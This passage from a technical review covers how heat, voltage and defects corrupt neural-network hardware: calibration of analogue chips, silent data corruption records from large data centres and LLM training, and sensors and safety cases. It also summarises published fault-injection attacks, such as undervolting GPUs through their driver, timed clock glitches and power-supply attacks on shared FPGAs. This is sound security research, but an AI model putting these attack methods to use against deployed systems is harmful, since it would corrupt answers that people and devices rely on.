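4. It reads each nonzero weight in the array, subtracts the correction from the table and writes the weight back.

If the chip returns to a temperature it has already met, it reuses the stored corrections.

Before correction, the output of one unit was on average 5.08 steps too low from −20 to 60 °C, with a standard deviation of 2.09 steps. Correction brought the average error to 0.09 steps but reduced the standard deviation only to 0.98. Singh and colleagues then used the measurements in a software version of a digit-recognition network.

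| Temperature | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|
| −20 °C | 36% | 85% |
| 27 °C | 85% | 85% |
| 60 °C | 27% | 89% |

The corrected network was four percentage points more accurate at 60 °C than at 27 °C, so at least 4% of its answers had changed even though the correction had restored its accuracy.

Rewriting most of the weights makes a weight update take about 30% longer, but the chip needs to do this only when the temperature changes. The correction table more than doubles the memory of a 32 × 32 array but adds only 7% to that of a 128 × 128 array.

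### Why differences between cells remain

Suppose three cells should each pass 10 microamperes, but after warming they pass 11.8, 12.0 and 12.2. The average has risen by 20%, so the chip divides every current by 1.2, giving 9.83, 10.0 and 10.17. With all three inputs on, the corrected currents add up to exactly 30, so a calibration that uses this input would find no error. With only the first input on, however, the result is 1.7% too low. No single factor can correct all three cells, because the first needs a smaller divisor than 1.2 and the third a larger one.

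To correct these remaining systematic differences, the chip would have to measure and adjust every cell at each temperature.

Some spread remains in Singh and colleagues' results because their table gives a separate correction for each weight and temperature but assumes an input in the middle of the range, which leaves errors at other inputs. They measured only one unit, so the accuracies in the table probably do not include mismatch between units, which would add to this spread.

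A chip can compute more accurately by correcting each column separately. In *Acore-CIM*, Numan, Singh and colleagues (2025) put a small processor beside a 36 × 32 array and used it to measure and correct the offset and gain of every column. This raised the ratio of signal to error by 6 to 8 decibels, so the typical error fell to 40–50% of its former size. After calibration, the columns reached 18 to 24 decibels. Numan and colleagues cite 20 to 22 decibels as the level that keeps the loss of accuracy within 5%, so the worst columns still fell short. They also note that a minimum level of random error remains.

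### A safe voltage for the most significant bits

Circuit designers can also choose which errors a digital chip makes. Xie and colleagues let large errors happen and replace abnormal results with zero. *GAVINA* (Fornt, Fontova-Musté and colleagues, 2025) prevents most large errors by lowering the voltage only while the chip works on the less significant bits.

One chip design multiplies numbers one pair of bits at a time. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes 16 such steps, whose results are weighted from 1 to 64. Running the six steps with the largest weights at a safe 0.55 volts protects 176 of the maximum total of 225, or 78%. The chip can run the other ten at 0.35 volts, where signals often arrive late, because errors in those steps change the product less. Memory and control circuits have separate power supplies, so these errors should not make the chip hang.

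On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, the design performed up to 20% more computation per unit of energy with a negligible loss of accuracy. Running every step at the low voltage nearly doubled efficiency but hurt accuracy. The first layer was extremely sensitive, so an optimisation program chose how many steps to protect in each layer.

These results come from simulations of a finished 12-nanometre layout. Simulating the logic gates took about two hours per image, so Fornt and colleagues built a faster model from the error rates they had observed. In those simulations, a wrong bit made errors in neighbouring bits more likely, which is further evidence against treating bit flips as independent. The model assumes that all the adding units behave alike, but on a real chip, one slow unit could produce many more errors than the model predicts. Fornt and colleagues did not design the circuit that switches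 between the two voltages.

### Altering the input to a fixed network

For users who cannot retrain a network or change the chip, *NeuralFuse* (Sun, Hsiung and colleagues, 2023) places a small second network in front of the original one. The small network adds a calculated pattern to each image so that the original network can still recognise the image when some of the original network's weights are wrong. During training, the small network has to produce images that both the undamaged network and ten copies of it with different random bit errors can recognise.

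An ordinary ResNet-18 with 1% of its weight bits wrong classified 38.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. One version of the added network raised this to 89.0%, but it lowered accuracy at normal voltage, where there are no bit errors, from 92.6% to 89.8%.

That version had been trained with ResNet-18. When Sun and colleagues used it with ResNet-50, which had not been part of its training, accuracy rose only from 26.1% to 36.1%. The standard deviation of accuracy between error patterns grew from 9.4 to 18 points, so the addition could make some chips less accurate. A version trained with VGG19 transferred better to some networks, but the results still varied.

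The added network must itself run at a safe voltage, and it delays every answer. Lowering the voltage of the weight memory saves about 30% of the memory's energy, but the version of the added network that worked best with ResNet-18 reduced that saving to 19%. With the smaller VGG11, the saving was only 6.6%.

### The four questions

| Remedy | Measurement of each chip | Systematic error | Conditions beyond training or calibration |
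|---|---|---|---|
| Varying noise level (Wang and colleagues) | Noise level only | Not tested | Works over a wide range of noise |
| Correction weights (*ThRIve*) | None | Not as a shared shift | Works at 50 simulated temperatures |
| Random bit errors (Stutz and colleagues) | None | Yes, fixed bad bits | Works on two measured chips |
| Self-calibration (Singh and colleagues) | Automatic | Yes, mainly the shared shift | Recalibrates at new temperatures |
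| Falling reference voltage (Monga and colleagues) | No look-up table | Yes, first-order shift | Measured from −20 to 60 °C |
| Protected bits (Fornt and colleagues) | None in the simulation | Limits the size of errors | Depends on how units vary |
| Altered input (Sun and colleagues) | None | Yes, fixed bad bits | Uneven on other networks |

In analogue chips, a circuit can remove a large shift that all the cells share, and training can make the network tolerate the smaller errors that remain. The BrainScaleS-2 comparison supports using both, since its best results generally came from combining calibration with training on the chip. However, training on the chip has to be repeated for every chip, while IBM's retraining is done once.

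There is much less evidence on worst cases than on averages. Random bit-error training has the strongest worst-case evidence, because it reduced the spread between 50 error patterns as well as the average error. But even if a network passes with all 50 patterns, up to 6% of chips could fail, at the 95% confidence level. If it passes with all ten patterns that Sun and colleagues used for each test, up to 26% could fail.

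## Records from processors in service

Most of the public evidence on wrong answers from chips in daily use comes from companies that run large data centres. Their chips are conventional digital processors at normal voltage, and most of them run work other than neural networks, such as databases and file compression. A healthy digital processor gives the right answer under all the conditions it is rated for, so these records are counts of defective chips. They contain little evidence about the shifts that heat causes in every analogue chip.

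Faults may behave similarly in undervolted accelerators and in the digital control around analogue arrays, because both use the same kinds of transistors and logic as these processors. The records also show that a temperature-dependent fault can stay hidden during a test and then appear in use, which could happen with any type of chip.

### Faulty processors at Alibaba Cloud

*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of more than one million general-purpose processors (CPUs) in 28 of Alibaba's data centres over 32 months. The tests used 633 programs from the chip maker that imitate cloud workloads and check the results.

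In the tests, 3.61 in every 10,000 processors (0.0361%) silently gave wrong results. The paper prints this figure with the sign for "per ten thousand", which is easy to misread as per cent or per thousand. The rate ranged from 0.08 to 9.29 per 10,000 across nine processor designs, and newer designs were no better than older ones.

About 90% of the faulty processors failed a test before they entered production. The rest passed all those tests, and some also passed several rounds of the tests that Alibaba runs every three months.

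An extended version of the study, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in Processors for Mitigating its Effects* (2024), adds the age at which faults appeared. Of the faults that arose after a processor was installed, 94% were found within three years. But Alibaba gives older processors less work and retires them after about five years, so the figure does not show how a chip would behave after 15 years in a car or a factory.

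The extended version also measures how large the errors were. Half of the wrong 32-bit floating-point results were off by less than 2.7%, because most of the flipped bits were in the number's digits rather than its scale. Omidi and colleagues saw a similar pattern on their undervolted graphics processor. Errors in integers were larger, with 35% of the wrong 32-bit results off by more than 100%. These larger errors matter for low-power accelerators, which often calculate with integers.

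### Faults that depend on heat

Wang and colleagues examined 27 of the faulty processors closely. In six of them, errors became exponentially more frequent as the temperature rose within the permitted range.

A fault whose error rate rises exponentially with temperature is hard to find in a cool test. If errors become ten times as frequent with every 10 °C rise, a test that takes ten minutes on average to produce an error at 75 °C would take 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours, at 55 °C.

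Some faults also occurred only above a certain temperature. On one processor, a test program failed only above 59 °C. The processor was at about 45 °C when idle, and several days of testing below 59 °C produced no errors. Faults that needed more heat also tended to occur less often once the processor was hot enough, which made them even harder to detect.

Three cases puzzled the researchers until they looked at the temperature:

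- One faulty core gave wrong results only when other cores on the same processor were busy, although it did not share the defective part with them. The cores shared a cooling system, so the busy ones made the faulty one hotter.
- On another processor, one test failed only if a particular other test ran before it. The earlier test left the processor hotter than the later one could make it by itself.
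- After an update to the testing software, a faulty processor produced fewer errors. The tests were the same, but the new software ran more efficiently and gave off less heat.

In the first two cases, a tester who ran each program alone on a cool processor would have passed a faulty chip. In the third, a tester might have concluded that the update had fixed something.

The errors depended on load as well as temperature. Hot processors are usually busy too, and operators record temperature and load without controlling them, so ordinary service records cannot separate their effects. Wang and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which other cores supplied most of the heat while they varied the load on the faulty core. The faulty core's temperature hardly changed, but it made more errors under heavier load. The researchers suspect that heavy use changes the voltage and temperature around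 individual transistors.

These processors made more errors when they were hotter, but on the undervolted FPGA boards that Salami and colleagues tested, accuracy was higher when the chip was warmer. Circuit theory allows for both results if late signals cause the errors, but Wang and colleagues did not establish that cause in their processors. They heated the processors but did not cool them below their normal working temperatures, so the study cannot show whether other faults appear only in the cold.

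### Limiting temperature during use

Finding every heat-dependent fault by testing would mean keeping all processors hot for a long time, which could damage them. Wang and colleagues instead designed Farron, a system that combines short tests with a limit on temperature during normal work.

Farron warms up the processor before testing it, then spends most of the testing time on programs that have found faults before. One round takes about an hour, compared with 10.6 hours for Alibaba's existing method. Between tests, Farron monitors the processor's temperature and briefly reduces its workload if it gets too hot.

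The researchers tested Farron on processors they already knew to be faulty. On average, Farron had to hold back work for only 0.864 seconds per hour to keep the temperature below 59 °C. Workloads that could trigger the heat-dependent faults ran for hours without a silent error.

However, if more than half of the recent temperature readings exceed the limit, Farron treats the higher temperature as normal for that program and raises the limit to avoid slowing the program all the time. It then runs longer tests to make up for the weaker protection. With the limit raised, a processor that always runs hot may still reach the temperature at which an undiscovered fault appears. A fixed limit, on the other hand, could make an outdoor device answer slowly for long periods in hot weather.

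### What tests in service catch

Meta's best-known case shows how narrow a fault can be. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that decompressed files and skipped any file whose calculated size was zero. Some files with valid contents went missing from a database. After a long search, engineers traced the problem to core 59 of one processor. When the core calculated 1.1 to the power of 53, it returned 0 instead of 156, but it calculated 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly. It made the same mistake every time, and the machine's logs showed no sign of the error.

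Testing such a core with the wrong numbers would not reveal the fault. Meta therefore uses two kinds of test. One runs for minutes while a machine is out of service for maintenance, which happens about every 180 days on average. The other runs for a fraction of a second alongside normal work and repeats often, with new numbers each time. The short tests found 70% of the known faulty processors within 15 days, while the maintenance tests took about six months to find the same ones. Only the maintenance tests found another 23%, and only the short tests found the remaining 7%.

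These percentages leave out faults that both kinds of test missed. Meta later added a third method, which needs no test programs and looks for unusual software errors that cluster on one core. It performed 41% better than the test-based methods, so those must have missed many faults.

Google has had a similar experience. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 0.1% of chips corrupt data silently because of defects that factory tests missed. The figure ranged from 0.03% to 0.19% across 11 platforms. Meta also reports about one silent fault per thousand devices. Alibaba's rate is roughly a third of that, but the companies used different chips and tests, so Alibaba's chips may not be more reliable.

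On one of Google's server platforms, tests run before the machines entered service found 12% of the defective ones. Later tests found another 29%, and warning signs such as repeated crashes led engineers to 49%. Checks that users had built into their own software caught the remaining 10%. These figures include machines that crashed as well as those that gave wrong answers.

Crashes can also be a sign of silent errors. In over 70% of cases where most of a machine's operating-system crashes occurred on a single core, further tests showed that the core also corrupted data silently. A product that restarts itself after a crash and keeps no record would lose this evidence.

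Mitra and colleagues discuss one possible reason factory tests miss so many defects. A marginal chip fails at some combinations of voltage, temperature and clock speed within its operating range and works at others. Testing the whole range thoroughly would take too long and cost too much. Even when Google sent selected defective chips back to their makers, the makers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of cases, partly because they could not recreate the conditions of use.

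Testing may also be incomplete even when it finds fewer new faulty chips. Google's engineers several times saw detections decline, as if they had found nearly all of them, and then found many more with additional tests. All these rates are therefore best read as minimums.

### Silent errors in AI training

Accelerators for neural networks have similar faults. Google added checks to thousands of training jobs on accelerators it knew were defective. The median rate was about one wrong output every 1,090 hours (45 days) of checking, or 916,000 per billion hours. For defective CPUs running a large set of tests, the median was about one every 1,220 hours.

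At Alibaba, by contrast, more than half of the pairings of a faulty processor with a test it failed produced an error at least once a minute. Wang and colleagues were rerunning programs they already knew triggered the fault. The same defective chip can therefore run one task almost without error and fail frequently on another.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training one of Meta's language models. Silent corruption caused six of them, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) by Ma, Pei and colleagues. They also cite Google's estimate that one such event occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

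In another run, on about 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors or silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) traces all 37 to seven machines. Some investigations took several days, and a faulty machine can keep causing damage until engineers identify it.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026) describes a system that detects silent errors during training. In 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs, and it slowed training by less than 1%. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At this rate, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would have an incident about every five days, and the owner of a single GPU would wait 220 years on average. Actual rates differ widely between owners, because a few have a faulty GPU that errs repeatedly and most have none.

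The only effect of temperature reported in the Llama 3 record is on training speed, which varied by 1–2% over the day because midday heat affected how the GPUs set their voltage and clock speed. The record does not relate silent errors to temperature.

Ma and colleagues studied how such errors affect a model. A cloud company gave them access to 15 machines that had failed its tests for silent corruption. The researchers trained the same models on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using software that made healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference had to come from the fault.

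Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as those from the healthy one. One faulty machine's model answered 90.3% of a set of reading-comprehension questions correctly, compared with 90.8% for the healthy machine's model, but the two gave different answers to 5.6% of the questions. This disagreement is no greater than Ma and colleagues got by shuffling the training data in another order, but an accuracy test alone would have missed most of it. On another machine, errors near the end of training reduced the model's accuracy on the same questions to zero.

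The standard warning sign in training is a jump in the loss, a running measure of the model's mistakes. One machine corrupted calculations throughout the experiments, yet its loss matched that of the healthy machine. This may be partly because the individual errors were small. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped single bits on purpose in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, and only flips in the exponent, which sets a number's scale, measurably worsened the loss.

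Measuring the errors also seemed to make them rarer. One machine made almost no errors when Ma and colleagues compared its results after every part of each layer, but its results were wrong at every step when they compared them less often. They think the frequent comparisons left the processors less busy. Checking a suspect chip frequently can therefore remove the conditions under which it fails.

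*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from a ByteDance training cluster. The usual small test programs missed more than 60% of defective devices, and the GPUs' temperature protection and error-correcting codes did not catch the faults either. Many faults arose only as the hardware aged. To deal with such faults, ByteDance reruns the exact training work that caused the trouble, with the same data, which has resolved 40 incidents.

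### Fewer records for inference

Public records contain much less information about inference, even though that is when people receive the answers. Meta warns that one persistent fault in a machine used for inference can affect thousands of people, but it does not publish a rate. In most research on silent errors in inference, experimenters inject the errors, which may differ from those that faulty chips produce.

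Errors are harder to notice in inference than in training. During training, engineers can watch the loss curve and repeat a step on another machine to check that the results match. A network in use usually answers each question once, and nobody has the correct answer to compare it with.

Repeating a calculation on a second chip does not always show whether the first chip made an error. The usual checks for silent corruption look for an exact match between two results, as tianpan.co's *When the Hardware Lies* (2026) points out, but healthy machines running language models do not always produce one. A GPU's rounding depends on the order in which it adds numbers, and that order can change with the number of other users' requests it is processing. In one test, a model gave 80 different answers to the same question asked 1,000 times, even though it was set to always choose the most likely next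 word. A check that treated every difference as a fault would raise constant false alarms.

Meta suggests recording the normal range of outputs for each artificial neuron and looking for departures from it. This takes a lot of computation, so a large service could apply it only to a sample of its answers. Meta also finds that large deviations are much easier to detect than small ones.

### Analogue chips in use

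Analogue AI chips do not seem to have a public service record comparable to Alibaba's, which took 32 months to collect. Three companies that develop them, EnCharge, TetraMem and Mythic, announced products or tape-outs (finished designs sent to the factory) in late 2026. These chips are too new to have such a record, and none of the three companies appears to have published failure rates from the field. Public evidence on how heat affects the accuracy of analogue chips still comes mainly from research chips in laboratories.

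Collecting such a history would also require different methods. Alibaba could call a processor faulty after one wrong result, but even a healthy analogue chip is slightly inexact, so an operator would have to choose a tolerance. If healthy chips stay within 5% of the exact result and the operator flags only larger errors, a chip whose outputs have shifted by 4% would pass, although that shift could change the answer for inputs with narrow margins.

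The operator could instead run a fixed set of test inputs on every chip at regular intervals and count how many answers have changed since installation. The operator would also need to record each chip's temperature, supply voltage and time since its last calibration, because otherwise a healthy chip on a hot day could be mistaken for a failing one.

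## Experiments in which an attacker changes the operating conditions

An attacker can disturb a chip for only an instant, during one particular layer of the network, whereas the weather heats or cools it regardless of what the network is calculating. Suppose a fault could strike at 1,000 points in a calculation but would change the answer at only ten of them. A random fault would change the answer 1% of the time, but an attacker who knew the ten points could change it every time. Failure limits based on random bit errors therefore do not apply to an attacker.

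### Random faults and chosen faults

In *SecONN*, Nishida, Midoh and colleagues (2024) studied photonic neural networks built from optical switches, which divide light between two outputs. They found that heating a single point on a real switch could completely swap its outputs. They then simulated a digit-recognition network with 97.8% accuracy and gave it one such fault at a time. Accuracy averaged 93.8% when the fault was in a random place, but fell to 2.5% when it was in the worst place, well below the 10% expected from guessing. An attacker would have to find that place and either control the chip's built-in heaters or have a way to heat a tiny spot from outside.

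In *Lightning*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap on real digital hardware. They attacked four image networks on three Nvidia graphics processors by briefly setting a voltage too low for the clock speed. The attacker must control the processor's driver, so it could be a cloud operator or an intruder who has taken over the operator's software. Because the attack does not read the customer's memory, the usual isolation between customers does not stop it.

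On one of the processors, faults at uncontrolled moments lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 6.8 percentage points. LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network, lost 4.2 points. When Qiu and colleagues aimed a few faults at calculations they had identified as sensitive, LeNet-5's accuracy on the same processor fell from 98.2% to 26.3%. They also made it report a wrong digit of their choice in 67.9% of attempts.

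The search for sensitive calculations uses the network's internal mathematics, so the attacker presumably needs a copy of the network as well as the driver. Qiu and colleagues ran their experiments on consumer graphics cards in a mock cloud service, using small images.

Omidi and colleagues undervolted an RTX 3090 with almost no loss of accuracy, but they needed it to stay stable for hours of training, whereas an attacker only has to push a chip beyond its guardband for a moment.

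Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures*, disturbed the clock of a small ARM microcontroller, an attack that requires physical access. They timed the disturbance so that the processor skipped part of the network's last step, which turns scores into probabilities. In a network that chooses between two classes, a successful disturbance turns a probability of 97% into 3%. The undisturbed network classified all 1,000 test images of 0s and 1s correctly, so if the attack succeeded on every image, every answer would be wrong.

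In that case all the weights and earlier layers are correct, so training the network to tolerate wrong weights would not help. The network is also as confident in the wrong answer as it was in the right one, so a system that refers doubtful cases to a person would not refer this one.

Researchers disagree about whether clock attacks are easier than voltage attacks. Lee and colleagues consider them easier because the power supply stays stable and the device is less likely to stop. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) describes them as harder, because the attacker has to reach the clock wiring, but more predictable in their effects. Which attack is easier probably depends on whether the chip uses an external clock.

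*Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* also notes that few researchers have studied deliberate voltage and clock faults in networks that learn to act by trial and error. The timing of a fault could matter even more in these networks, since errors harmed the Minecraft agent much more at some moments than at others.

### Attacks through the power supply

Some attackers need neither the driver nor physical access. In *DeepStrike*, Luo, Gongye and colleagues (2021) studied an FPGA that several cloud customers share. The customers have separate circuits, memory and clocks, but they all draw power through the same wires, so a burst of current in one customer's circuit lowers the voltage in the others.

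The attacker in this experiment knew nothing about the network and could not see its inputs or outputs. But each kind of layer draws power in its own pattern, so the attacker's circuit could detect which layer was running from small changes in the shared voltage. On a small board that stood in for a cloud machine, LeNet-5 classified 96.17% of digits correctly before the attack. Thousands of disturbances timed to its second convolutional layer lowered accuracy by up to 14%, while disturbances at random moments lowered it much less. *Deep-Dup* (2020) describes another attack that uses one customer's power draw to corrupt another's network.

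The loss was smaller than on the graphics processors, probably because the attacker could target a layer but not individual calculations. The longest-running layer was not the most sensitive, so disturbing the chip for as long as possible would not have done the most damage per disturbance.

Disturbing the supply voltage can harm an analogue network without delaying any signal. In *Analysis of Power-Oriented Fault Injection Attacks on Spiking Neural Networks*, Nagarajan, Li and colleagues (2022) simulated analogue neurons that fire when their charge reaches a threshold. A 20% drop in supply voltage lowered the thresholds by about 18% and weakened the input pulses by 32%.

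If the whole network shares one power supply, an attacker needs access only to the power connection. Nagarajan and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 84.93% in the worst case. This must be a relative figure, because the undisturbed network was only 75.92% accurate. The fall leaves an accuracy of about 11%, close to that of guessing.

The loss of accuracy depends greatly on which part of the network the attacker reaches. Weaker input pulses alone reduced accuracy by 1.5%. Lower thresholds reduced it by 7.32% when applied to one layer of neurons and by 84.52% when applied to another. An attacker would need something like a focused laser to reach a single layer. The simulated fault was also present during training, so these figures do not show how a brief voltage dip would affect a network that had already been trained.

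| Target | Access needed | Hardware or simulation | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors (Qiu and colleagues) | Control of the driver | Hardware | 97.6–99.1% | 37% on average with faults planned in advance, 31% with faults chosen for each image |
| Microcontroller (Lee and colleagues) | Physical contact | Hardware | 100%, two classes | Answer reversed when the attack succeeds |
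| Shared FPGA (Luo and colleagues) | A share of the same chip | Hardware, prototype board | 96.2% | About 82% |
| Analogue spiking network (Nagarajan and colleagues) | The power connection | Simulation | 75.9% | About 11% |
| Photonic network (Nishida and colleagues) | Heaters or local heating | One switch measured, network simulated | 97.8% | 2.5% at worst |

All five networks in the table did fairly easy image tasks. Analogue and photonic chips look the most fragile, but those are the results that rest on simulation. The survey *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) describes another possible attack route, in which heat spreads from one memory cell and causes faults in its neighbours.

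### Hardware noise against altered inputs

Attackers can also alter a network's input instead of tampering with the chip. An adversarial input is an image or text with small, deliberate changes that lead a network to a wrong answer. The imprecision of analogue hardware can help protect a network against such inputs.

Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, tested this on IBM's 64-core phase-change chip. They ran a CIFAR-10 image network and altered the images using three methods. To compare platforms fairly, they counted only images that the network had classified correctly beforehand. The chip resisted all three methods better than a digital version with 4-bit weights, a software version trained with noise, and the original network. The chip's accuracy on unaltered images was 84.31%, about four points below the original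 network's.

In that comparison, Lammie and colleagues prepared the altered images for the chip on a software model of it. When they then gave the attacker full access to the chip itself, the attacks worked better, but still less well than attacks on the digital version. Images prepared on one analogue chip are also specific to that chip, which makes it harder to attack thousands of devices at once.

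Lammie and colleagues then used their software model to adjust several kinds of noise until each reduced accuracy by the same amount. Noise added to an array's outputs protected the network better than noise in its weights, perhaps because the effect of weight noise depends on the input. Errors that were set when the weights were written and then stayed the same helped as much as noise that changed with every run. The noise also protected RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, in a simulation. The researchers expect the protection to weaken as analogue chips become more precise.

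*Using Undervolting as an On-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* proposes deliberately causing errors in a digital chip to detect adversarial images. The chip processes each image once at normal voltage and once at reduced voltage, and treats the image as adversarial if the two answers differ. This works because the errors change the answers for adversarial images more often than for ordinary ones.

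The method detected an average of 77% of adversarial images on one network and 90% on another. In one set of tests, it detected 92% to 100% of images from the more elaborate attacks but only 70% from one of the simplest, and it was wrong about roughly one ordinary image in ten. The method runs the network twice, which doubles the time and uses about 70% more energy. Another version runs the network only at the reduced voltage, which saves about 30% of the energy but restores the right answer for only 50–55% of altered images.

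These results come from injected errors, not real undervolting. Omidi and colleagues note that most earlier defences of this kind also simulated the errors in software. Their own method uses real low-voltage errors, but only during training.

### How averaging weakens the noise defence

Most methods of altering an image use the gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error. On a noisy network, a single measurement of the gradient may point in the wrong direction. An attacker can average many measurements, which divides the noise by the square root of the number of measurements. If the noise is ten times as large as the gradient, averaging 10,000 measurements reduces the noise to a tenth of the gradient.

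In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked mainly by making the gradient hard to use. New attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly. Two of the defeated defences relied on randomness, and the attacks reduced their networks' accuracy to 0%.

Researchers who propose a random defence now have to check for this weakness, according to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022). In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that passing the usual checks does not prove that a defence is secure, because those checks do not detect every case.

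The objection applies only partly to the IBM chip. Two of the three methods that Lammie and colleagues used do not need gradients, so the chip's resistance cannot come from spoiled gradients alone. But those methods rely on the network's answers, which an attacker can also average over repeated queries. Averaging does not remove fixed errors in the weights, but an attacker with the chip can estimate the actual weights from its inputs and outputs, as Lammie and colleagues did.

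*Using Undervolting as an On-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* also tested two attackers who knew about the defence. One prepared images on a network with random errors, and the other prepared them on a different device with the same defence. The method still detected 81% to 100% of their images, depending on the error rate. Neither attacker had the victim's device, so neither could learn its particular errors. Hardware noise makes an attack slower and harder to reuse, but these tests do not show that it would stop a patient attacker who has the victim's device.

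### Sensors

A chip can include a circuit that detects the disturbance itself. He, Su and Yang (2025), in *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation*, built a small one that compares each clock pulse with an internal delay. Tampering with the clock changes the clock pulse, while changing the voltage or temperature or applying an electromagnetic pulse changes the delay. In either case the two no longer match, and the circuit raises an alarm within the same clock cycle.

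He and colleagues sort clock disturbances into 12 basic types. One monitor detects nine of them, and a pair detects all 12. An older kind of sensor, which detects signals that arrive just after the clock edge, misses skipped clock cycles and some shifts in timing. The new monitors are small enough to spread across a chip, which matters because heat and electromagnetic pulses can affect only one small area.

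The monitor has a tolerance so that normal variation in the clock does not trigger the alarm. On a digital chip, this is safe if the tolerance is smaller than the timing margin. On an analogue array, a voltage change too small to trigger the alarm could still shift the currents and change an answer. The monitor also does not detect a laser that flips a stored bit directly, so He and colleagues recommend separate light sensors for that attack.

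An ordinary temperature sensor can detect when a whole photonic chip warms up but may miss a single heated point. Nishida and colleagues instead add a checksum to the network's last layer. They train the network to keep the sum of the first half of the outputs close to the sum of the second half, and a large difference raises an alarm. The check misses faults that change both sums equally, so they repeat it with light of other wavelengths. In simulation, this detected 88.7% of the wrong answers that attacks caused.

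Nagarajan and colleagues propose adding a spare neuron with a constant input to each layer of a spiking network. If the neuron's output spike count changes by 10% or more, the chip reports an attack. This adds about 1% to the area and power but detects only local voltage changes, so it would not catch an attacker who lowers the supply voltage of the whole chip.

### Separate supplies and locked controls

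Separate power supplies would block the attack on the shared FPGA, because a burst of current in one customer's circuit could no longer lower the voltage in another's, but they would not stop an attacker who can reach the network's own supply.

A stable reference voltage protects an analogue network more directly, by holding the neurons' thresholds steady when the supply voltage changes. Nagarajan and colleagues estimate that this would reduce the loss of accuracy to about zero. The reference circuit they cite varies by 0.56% for supplies between 0.85 and 1 volt, but their simulated attack lowered the supply to 0.8 volts. Using larger transistors in one neuron design reduced the loss of accuracy at 0.8 volts from 85.65% to 3.49%, but used 25% more power.

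Manufacturers can also lock the voltage and clock settings. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) reports that some have disabled all software access to them. Qiu and colleagues suggest a less restrictive lock that accepts only approved pairs of voltage and clock speed. Separate limits on each are not enough, because a permitted voltage can be too low for a permitted clock speed. The lock has to be in the hardware because the attacker they consider controls the driver.

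Locks prevent attacks through software, but they do not detect anything or stop an attacker who has access to the power cable or shares the same power supply. A complete lock also prevents owners from undervolting their own chips to save energy.

### Repeated computation

Running a calculation twice and comparing the answers detects faults that affect the two runs differently. If an attacker causes the same fault in both runs, the chip gets the same wrong answer twice and accepts it. *SoK* (2025), an introduction to fault attacks, reports that precisely timed clock disturbances have been reproducible every time in existing experiments. Running the second calculation on another chip, with its own clock and power supply, makes it harder to cause the same fault in both runs but costs more.

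Lee and colleagues add software checks to the final step of the network instead of repeating the whole calculation. The checks need little extra computation and prevented the misclassifications in their experiments, but they protect only that step. If a disturbance in an earlier layer produced wrong scores, the final step would process them correctly and the checks would not detect the error.

On an analogue chip, the comparison also has to tolerate ordinary noise, and an attacker could change a close answer while staying within that tolerance.

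## Safety standards and the case for trusting a deployed chip

A maker cannot run every input on every chip at every temperature and voltage, so trust in a deployed chip rests partly on an argument. Safety engineers call it a safety case or an assurance argument. For a neural network on a chip, it has five premises:

1. The network was accurate enough when the maker tested it.
2. The tested chips represent the ones the maker ships.
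3. The conditions in use lie within those the maker tested.
4. If the conditions or the answers leave that range, the device detects it.
5. The device then reaches a safe state in time.

Detection and the safe state matter only when one of the other premises fails, but then both have to hold.

### A pedestrian detector in winter and summer

Suppose a company sells a battery-powered pedestrian detector that sits behind a car's windscreen and can apply the brakes. It gives each image a score for "pedestrian" and a score for "clear road". Its analogue chip runs its transistors below their threshold voltage and follows the Pisa chip's correction rule, which sets the read voltage to 1.15 volts at 30 °C and changes it by 3 millivolts per degree. The company tested five chips at 0, 30 and 60 °C with a full battery.

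When the chip starts at −15 °C, the rule sets the supply at 1.285 volts, but a cold battery delivers less voltage under load and the supply reaches only 1.21 volts. This 75-millivolt shortfall has the same effect as 25 °C of uncorrected cooling. At 2.7% per degree, the gain g falls to about 0.51. Suppose an image of a pedestrian scores 4.0g for "pedestrian" and 2.6g + 1.0 for "clear road". At full gain (g = 1), the scores are 4.0 and 3.6. At the reduced gain they are 2.0 and 2.3, so the detector misses the pedestrian.

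In July, the car has been parked in the sun, and the chip restarts at 70 °C. The temperature sensor, at the edge of the circuit board, reads 60 °C, so the correction falls 10 °C short and the gain, g, rises to 1.3. An empty street scores 3.0g for "pedestrian" and 2.2g + 1.0 for "clear road". At a gain of 1, "clear road" scores higher, 3.2 to 3.0. At 1.3, "pedestrian" scores higher, 3.90 to 3.86, and the car brakes even though no one is there.

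No component has failed in either case.

| Premise | What would make it false | In the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate when tested | Test images unlike those in use, or an average that hides errors in one class | Too few images of people in winter coats |
| Tested chips represent shipped chips | A small or hand-picked sample, or a later change at the factory | Five chips from one batch |
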